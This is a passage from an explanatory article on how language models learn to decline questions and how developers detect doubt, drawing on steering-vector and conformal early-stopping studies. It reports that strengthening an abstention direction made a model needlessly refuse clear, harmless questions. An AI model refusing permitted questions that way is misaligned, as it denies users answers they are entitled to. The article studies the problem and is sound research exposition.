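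All these problems have definite answers, so the training taught the models to recognise problems they couldn't solve, but not problems whose answer nobody could determine. The researchers suggest asking again when a model declines. On the logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of the model trained with a penalty of 1 from 77.5% to 92.5%, because a fresh attempt often succeeded. But on a list where the rules disagree, asking until the model names a term would only replace a correct refusal with a guess. To teach a model to decline such lists, a developer would have to include them in training and reward ⊥ for them.

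### Signals of doubt inside and outside the model

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also looked for abstention in a model's internal calculations. They compared three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the relevant detail. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because several films have that name, and adding "2006" makes it clear.

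For each reason to decline, one experiment used 64 pairs of questions, where one question in each pair called for declining and the other didn't. It recorded the numbers that pass between the layers of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Subtracting the average for the questions that didn't call for declining from the average for those that did gave a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often.

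A direction for one reason to decline also affected declining for the other two, and the three directions partly overlapped. This suggests that the model has a shared tendency to decline. Strengthening that tendency also made the model needlessly decline more clear and harmless questions. The study didn't use sequences, but ambiguity roughly corresponds to rules that disagree, and missing knowledge to a rule set that lacks the right one. If the same overlap exists for sequences, a model's "I don't know" would not reveal which of the two had happened, so a test should score the stated reason as well as whether the model declines.

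A simpler signal is the text that a model writes while it reasons. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, collected 102 phrases that suggest missing information, such as "without the details". One of their methods uses them to stop the model before it commits to an answer:

1. Run the model on a set of answerable questions and track how frequent the phrases are as each piece of reasoning grows.
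2. Record the highest frequency that each piece reaches.
3. Use conformal prediction to choose a threshold that at most 5%, say, of new answerable questions should exceed.
4. On a new question, stop the model if the frequency goes above the threshold, and return "I don't know" or ask for clarification.

The method limits needless refusals to 5% if the new answerable questions come from the same source as the old ones. For sequences, a designer could set the threshold using only lists whose next term is determined, which helps because nobody can foresee every way a list might fit no rule. But the method doesn't limit unwarranted answers. It detects only uncertainty that appears in the model's written output, and if that output mentions only doubling after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, there is no uncertainty to detect.
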